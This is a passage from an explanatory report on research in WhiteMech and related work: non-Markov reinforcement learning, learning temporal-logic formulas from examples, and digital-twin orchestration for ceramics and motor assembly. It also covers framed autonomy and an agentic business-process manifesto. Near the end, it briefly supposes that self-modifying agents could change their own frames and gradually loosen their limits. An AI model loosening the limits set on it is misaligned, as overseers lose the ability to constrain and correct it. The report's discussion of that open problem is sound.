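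In *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes*, Ronca, Licks and De Giacomo (2022) improved the method by using the unfinished automaton to guide exploration. Where the automaton is complete, the agent plans its moves, either to earn rewards or to reach the unfinished part. In the unfinished part, it acts at random. In experiments, the method handled a version of the corridor with 64 columns. On an 8 × 8 grid where the agent's position reading failed a fifth of the time, the agent learned to keep track of its position and reached optimal behaviour after about 500,000 episodes, which is feasible in a simulator but not for a robot moving around a real room.

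The method did badly where distinguishability was low. It never settled on a good policy in the most difficult versions of two test problems, a maze that turns the agent around and a set of slot machines in which one breaks down. Ronca and colleagues also compared it with an earlier method by Icarte and colleagues, and each method failed on the other's test problems. The title of *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) suggests that distinguishability is still an active topic.

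Agents that receive a task's automaton need far less data if they also build a model of the environment. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025), an algorithm that does both needed 3,800 to 5,800 interactions on each of the four largest test problems. An established algorithm that receives the same automaton but builds no model of the environment needed half a million to ten million.

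### Learning formulas from examples

With bolts, masks and synthesis, somebody has to write the formula. A program could instead infer it from examples of good and bad behaviour. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025) defines the input as two finite sets of traces, positive and negative. The program has to find a formula, usually a short one, that is true on every positive trace and false on every negative trace.

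A short formula can fit the example traces without expressing the intended property. If the positive traces are "red, blue" and "red, empty, blue", and the only negative one is "blue, red", then the intended formula "eventually (red and eventually blue)" fits, but so does "red", which only requires the first cell to be red. Adding the positive trace "empty, red, blue" rules out "red", but "not blue" still fits.

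Finding a formula that fits is also hard in general. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-complete for almost all standard fragments of LTL, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. *Towards ILP-based LTLf passive learning* (2026), by Ielo, Law and colleagues, including De Giacomo, presents a newer approach. According to the short version from 2023, earlier tools tried candidate formulas one by one and used one example at a time to reject them. The new method uses inductive logic programming, which infers logical rules from examples, and narrows the search with the whole set of examples. In experiments, Ielo and colleagues found it more efficient than traditional methods based on propositional satisfiability.

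When the examples fit several formulas, a faster search cannot determine which one is intended. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) addresses this with questions whose answers distinguish between the candidates. In the colour example, a program could ask whether "red, red" is acceptable, and a "no" would rule out "not blue".

Programs can infer assumptions about the environment in a similar way. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) presents a tool that learns both a system's guarantees and its assumptions about its environment, expressed in a restricted form of LTL. But if a log covers only one month, and a door never stayed shut for more than two steps during that month, a program may infer that it never will.

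### Models written by generative AI

Language models offer another source of environment models. CORDIS's results article mentions this as a direction for later research, and other researchers are already testing it. The survey *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025) covers work that uses language models to turn plain-language descriptions into planning models, including the initial situation, the goal, and the actions with their conditions and effects. It also covers methods for finding and repairing mistakes in these models.

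Acitelli, Marella and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Domain Models for Automated Planning from Natural Language Descriptions*, split the job into a series of extraction and refinement steps. They tested their method on 30 benchmark tasks, with human experts and a language model as judges, and report that the resulting domain models were syntactically correct and semantically coherent.

A coherent model can still be wrong about a particular room. If the description does not mention that other people use the door, the language model may write that only the robot can open or shut it. A strategy computed from the resulting model could fail if someone else shut the door. Recorded traces can reveal the error if they show the door shutting while the robot is elsewhere, but rare events may never appear in them.

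## Applications in manufacturing and business processes

In a factory, the environment model can come from the equipment. Some machines come with a digital twin, a software counterpart that reports the machine's state and accepts commands, and engineers can build twins for workers and suppliers too. De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues use these twins to decide which machine, worker or supplier should carry out each step of a production process in *Digital twin composition in smart manufacturing via Markov decision processes* (2023). WhiteMech partly funded their work.

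### Making ceramics

One example is a ceramics manufacturer with an eight-step process: provisioning, moulding, drying, first baking, enamelling, painting, second baking and shipping. Some steps are followed by a check. Several machines or workers may be able to do the same step, and a program called the orchestrator chooses between them.

De Giacomo and colleagues model each twin as a small MDP. There are three types:

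- A supplier, who handles provisioning or shipping, has a single state and a fixed cost, and always delivers.
- A worker goes from "available" to "done" at a fixed cost, and the check makes the worker available again for free.
- A machine goes from "available" to "done" or, with some probability, to "broken". The check makes it available again, but if it is broken, the factory pays for a repair.

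When a new product or batch starts, the orchestrator retrieves current costs and failure probabilities from the twins and combines their models into one large MDP. Each state of this MDP includes the state of every twin, the stage the process has reached and the next step. The only decision is which twin to assign that step to. The orchestrator computes the policy with the highest expected total reward, counting costs as negative rewards, and sends the commands. After each step, it collects the new figures and updates the policy.

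The approach extends the Roman model, which De Giacomo and others developed from 2003 to combine web services. In the original model, every service responded predictably, which is unrealistic for machines that wear out and break.

Two theorems support the method. By the first, an orchestrator with the highest expected reward always completes the process if some orchestrator can do so however the twins behave, and if every possible history has a positive total reward.

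For a fixed sequence of steps, this is because an orchestrator that may fail to complete the sequence gets a value of zero, which is less than any positive reward. The second assumption matters because costs count as negative rewards. Without it, an orchestrator that finished a product at a cost of 20 would score −20, lower than one that failed. De Giacomo and colleagues solve this by adding a constant to every reward. The proof does not cover processes that can branch, where a large enough saving on one branch could outweigh failure on another.

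The second theorem assumes that whichever twin a policy picks can always perform the step. Under this assumption, the best policy for the combined MDP is also the best orchestrator. A machine that could break permanently would violate the assumption, but repairs help the ceramics model meet it by always returning broken machines to service.

### Wear and maintenance

In the ceramics model, machines wear out with use but workers do not. A new machine costs 1 per use and has a 5% chance of breaking. Each use adds 1 to the cost and 5 percentage points to the chance of breaking.

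The paper's text gives no repair or worker costs, so this illustration uses a repair cost of 10 and a worker's charge of 5 for painting. Ignoring discounting, the machine's expected cost is its cost of use plus 10 times its chance of breaking.

| Run | Cost of using the machine | Chance of breaking | Expected cost including repair | Who paints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 1.5 | machine |
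| 2 | 2 | 10% | 3.0 | machine |
| 3 | 3 | 15% | 4.5 | machine |
| 4 | 4 | 20% | 6.0 | worker, for 5 |

The worker takes over on the fourth run. Without the risk of a repair, the machine would still be cheaper on that run, costing 4 compared with 5 for the worker.

From then on the machine would never paint again, because it doesn't recover while idle. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore added scheduled maintenance, which resets a machine's cost and chance of breaking to their initial values. After maintenance, the painting machine's expected cost is 1.5 again, and it resumes painting.

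If maintenance follows every fourth run, four runs of painting cost 1.5 + 3 + 4.5 + 5 = 14, compared with 20 for the worker alone, so maintenance is worthwhile only if it costs less than 6. The orchestrator sends maintenance requests at regular intervals without making this calculation. It also treats current wear as fixed when it plans, so it ignores the wear that its own choices will cause. That does no harm in this example, but it could if one machine served two steps and only one of them had a lower-cost alternative.

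### What the orchestrator cannot handle

When De Giacomo and colleagues published the paper, they had not deployed the system in a factory, and they used no factory data. In their freely available implementation, each machine, worker and supplier is a separate Python program, and the wear figures are assumptions. The implementation shows that the orchestrator switches from machine to worker as intended, but it does not show how much money a factory would save.

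They also assume that all the twins use the same names for the same actions. Twins from different vendors may use different names, and somebody would then have to match the terms before the orchestrator could combine the models.

A more fundamental limit is that the orchestrator cannot handle unexpected exceptions. De Giacomo and colleagues give the example of losing the shipping service. The shipping supplier's model has only one state, in which shipping always succeeds, so the combined MDP has no state in which shipping is unavailable. The orchestrator can handle a broken machine, by contrast, because "broken" is one of the machine's states.

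The orchestrator adapts only to conditions that somebody has put into the models, which falls short of the project's aim. The project's final report describes self-programming as the ability to adapt to "new, unexpected conditions". An engineer could add an "unavailable" state for the shipping supplier, but would have to anticipate the need for it. De Giacomo and colleagues suggest that techniques for finding replacement services automatically might help.

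The method still saves engineers much of the work the project was meant to spare them. They describe once how each machine can fail, and the orchestrator computes how to respond to every combination of failures.

### Putting the finished product first

Later in 2023, three of the same researchers, De Giacomo, Favorito and Silo, pointed out in *Composition of Nondeterministic and Stochastic Services for LTLf Task Specifications* that the ceramics method does not guarantee that completing the process takes priority over the rewards and costs of the individual twins.

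Suppose a machine does a job at a cost of 1 but has a 10% chance of breaking beyond repair, which ruins the product. A worker does the same job at a cost of 5 and never fails. If the finished product is worth 30, the expected total is 0.9 × 30 − 1 = 26 for the machine and 30 − 5 = 25 for the worker. An orchestrator that maximizes this total picks the machine and loses a tenth of the products. It would pick the worker only if the product were worth more than 40. The second theorem does not prevent this, because it assumes that no machine breaks for good.

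The new method maximizes the probability of success first, then considers cost only among the policies that achieve that maximum. It would therefore pick the worker regardless of the product's value. The task is now an LTLf formula about the actions, so the orchestrator can choose the order of the steps as well as who does them. A run succeeds when the formula is true and every twin is in a state where it may stop.

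To compute the policy, the method turns the formula into an automaton, combines it with the twins' models into one MDP and solves that in two stages. The first stage finds the highest possible probability of success and removes every choice that would lower it. The second finds the remaining policy with the lowest expected cost. This also rules out policies that preserve their chance of success forever without finishing, because every action has a cost and their total cost would be infinite.

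The 2026 version by De Giacomo and colleagues illustrates the priority with garden robots. One robot plucks fruit at a lower cost than another, but has a 0.1 probability of entering a state from which it can never finish, so the orchestrator uses the other one. This version also covers safety tasks, such as never plucking anything. For these, the orchestrator first maximises the probability of never breaking the rule and then minimises the average cost per step.

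A strict order of priorities also has a drawback. If one worker were only slightly more reliable than another but charged a thousand times as much, the orchestrator would have to choose the more reliable one. A factory manager would probably accept a small risk to avoid that bill, and adding the rewards together allows this compromise.

Both methods may scale poorly. The 2026 paper's upper bound on computing time grows exponentially with the number of twins, and a single manufacturing process may involve hundreds of machines, people and organisations, according to the ceramics paper. Neither paper reports running times.

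### The electric motor

The 2026 paper applies the LTLf method to electric motor assembly. The factory builds or fetches the stator, rotor and inverter in any order, then assembles the motor and gives it a running-in test. It may also run an electric test or a full static test, but not both, because the static test includes the electric one. Painting is optional.

LTLf suits this process better than a fixed list of steps would, because the process leaves several choices open. De Giacomo and colleagues describe it in DECLARE, a graphical language in which each arrow or label represents a constraint, such as "assemble the motor only after building the rotor". Each type of constraint translates into LTLf.

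The twins are also more realistic than in the ceramics case. A machine must be configured before each job, and it can be found unusable during configuration or break while working. Workers can also fail, and in the model they cannot then return to service.

De Giacomo and colleagues call the motor case a "conceptual validation". It shows that engineers can express a realistic process and its twins in the form the method requires. But the researchers give no values for the probabilities or costs and do not compute an orchestrator. They leave an implementation with PRISM and Storm, two established tools for analysing probabilistic models, for future work. The method's correctness rests on its proofs, and the motor case provides no evidence of how fast the method runs or how much it would save.

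An earlier version of the motor case did come with software. In *Modeling resilient cyber-physical processes and their composition from digital twins*, De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues (2022) use Lydia to translate the process into a DFA. They also provide a Python script that anyone can run to explore how the choice of machine or worker depends on failure probabilities, repair costs and the relative priority of money and product quality. The paper does not report the script's results.

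In the 2022 paper, if the machine building the stator breaks, the attempt to build that motor fails and the orchestrator has to make a new plan. Finished components go into the warehouse, where the next attempt can use them at no further economic cost. This is self-programming in the project's sense, as long as the model includes that kind of breakdown.

### Framed autonomy

Traditional business process management software follows a prescribed sequence of steps. In 2023, Marlon Dumas and colleagues, including De Giacomo, published a manifesto for AI-augmented systems that would have more freedom. The project's final report lists WhiteMech's influence on this manifesto among its achievements, though De Giacomo was also an author of the report.

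One of the manifesto's central ideas is framed autonomy. In the abstract of his Oxford talk *Towards framed autonomy*, De Giacomo (2023) explains that the system has "maximally permissive freedom" within its current frame, the limits that apply to it at the time. He connects this with reactive synthesis. A synthesizer normally returns one winning strategy, but a framed system should be free to follow any winning strategy, so the task is to characterise the whole set.

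Suppose a program must pay an invoice by day 30, but only after a manager approves it, which can take up to five days. The program can ask for approval as late as day 25. If it waited on day 25, it would break no rule, but it could no longer guarantee paying on time. A synthesizer can detect this by computing the states from which the program can still guarantee on-time payment. It would then forbid waiting on day 25 but allow it on any earlier day.

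Remaining in those states is enough if the frame contains only prohibitions, but not if the program also has to achieve something and has no deadline. The program could postpone the payment every day and never win, even though it could always still make the payment the next day. A description of all the winning strategies has to exclude such endless delay.

Framed autonomy fits the white-box aim well because managers can set limits without prescribing every step, and can check in advance that a frame leaves the program at least one way to succeed. As with any synthesized strategy, this guarantee depends on the model. For example, if the model doesn't account for the manager being on holiday for a week, a request on day 25 will be too late.

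### Agents in business processes

The second manifesto, *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026), extends the idea to organisations in which people and AI agents work together. The manifesto, which De Giacomo also co-authored, argues that agents need four capabilities.

| Capability | What an agent must be able to do |
| --- | --- |
| framed autonomy | make its own decisions within the limits that apply to it |
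| explainability | give reasons for its behaviour that people and other agents can understand |
| conversational actionability | discuss the process with people and other agents, and act on what they agree |
| self-modification | adjust how it handles a single case, or change the process for future cases |

Calvanese and colleagues distinguish operational frames, which specify how to do the work, from normative frames, which specify what is required, permitted or forbidden. In their example, an agent has to reject late student assignments. An operational frame might specify that it looks up the student's name, records it in a database and then sends an email. A normative frame might only forbid deleting the assignment without informing the student, which lets the agent choose the order of the steps.

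The manifesto proposes research on algorithms that derive operational instructions from goals, normative frames and information about the environment, and prove that the instructions comply. WhiteMech's synthesizers already do something similar for tasks in LTLf. However, LTLf has no built-in notions of obligation or permission, which Calvanese and colleagues want to add to languages such as DECLARE. The synthesizers mostly assume a single decision-maker. In a company, several agents may make decisions, each with only partial knowledge of what the others do, and it may be unclear who is responsible when they break a rule together.

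WhiteMech's self-programming would find another way to handle one unusual order. Self-modification is broader: Calvanese and colleagues also want agents to learn from many such cases and make lasting changes to the process. These changes can alter the agents' own frames, the limits meant to keep them safe. Calvanese and colleagues leave open when an agent should hand control back to a person and how people should approve proposed changes. Without good answers, an agent could gradually loosen its own limits.

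Explainability is the capability closest to the white-box requirement, and in the manifesto it is a condition for deploying agents. It is largely unsolved. For example, an agent's log may record that one action followed another but not whether the first caused the second, so an explanation based on their order could be wrong.

Calvanese and colleagues deliberately leave it to others to implement all four capabilities, and they do not mention WhiteMech in their acknowledgements. The manifesto is therefore better evidence of where De Giacomo and his co-authors want the field to go than of what the grant achieved.

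### Smart spaces

The project's third promised application, smart spaces, seems to have yielded much less. The final report lists it as a driving application but gives no results for it, and its account of how WhiteMech's methods were transferred to practice covers only business process management and smart manufacturing. The 2022 motor paper mentions the Internet of Things only as motivation. A twin for a lamp or a heating system could take the same form as a twin for a machine, so the orchestrator might also work in a building, but the final report does not mention anyone trying this.
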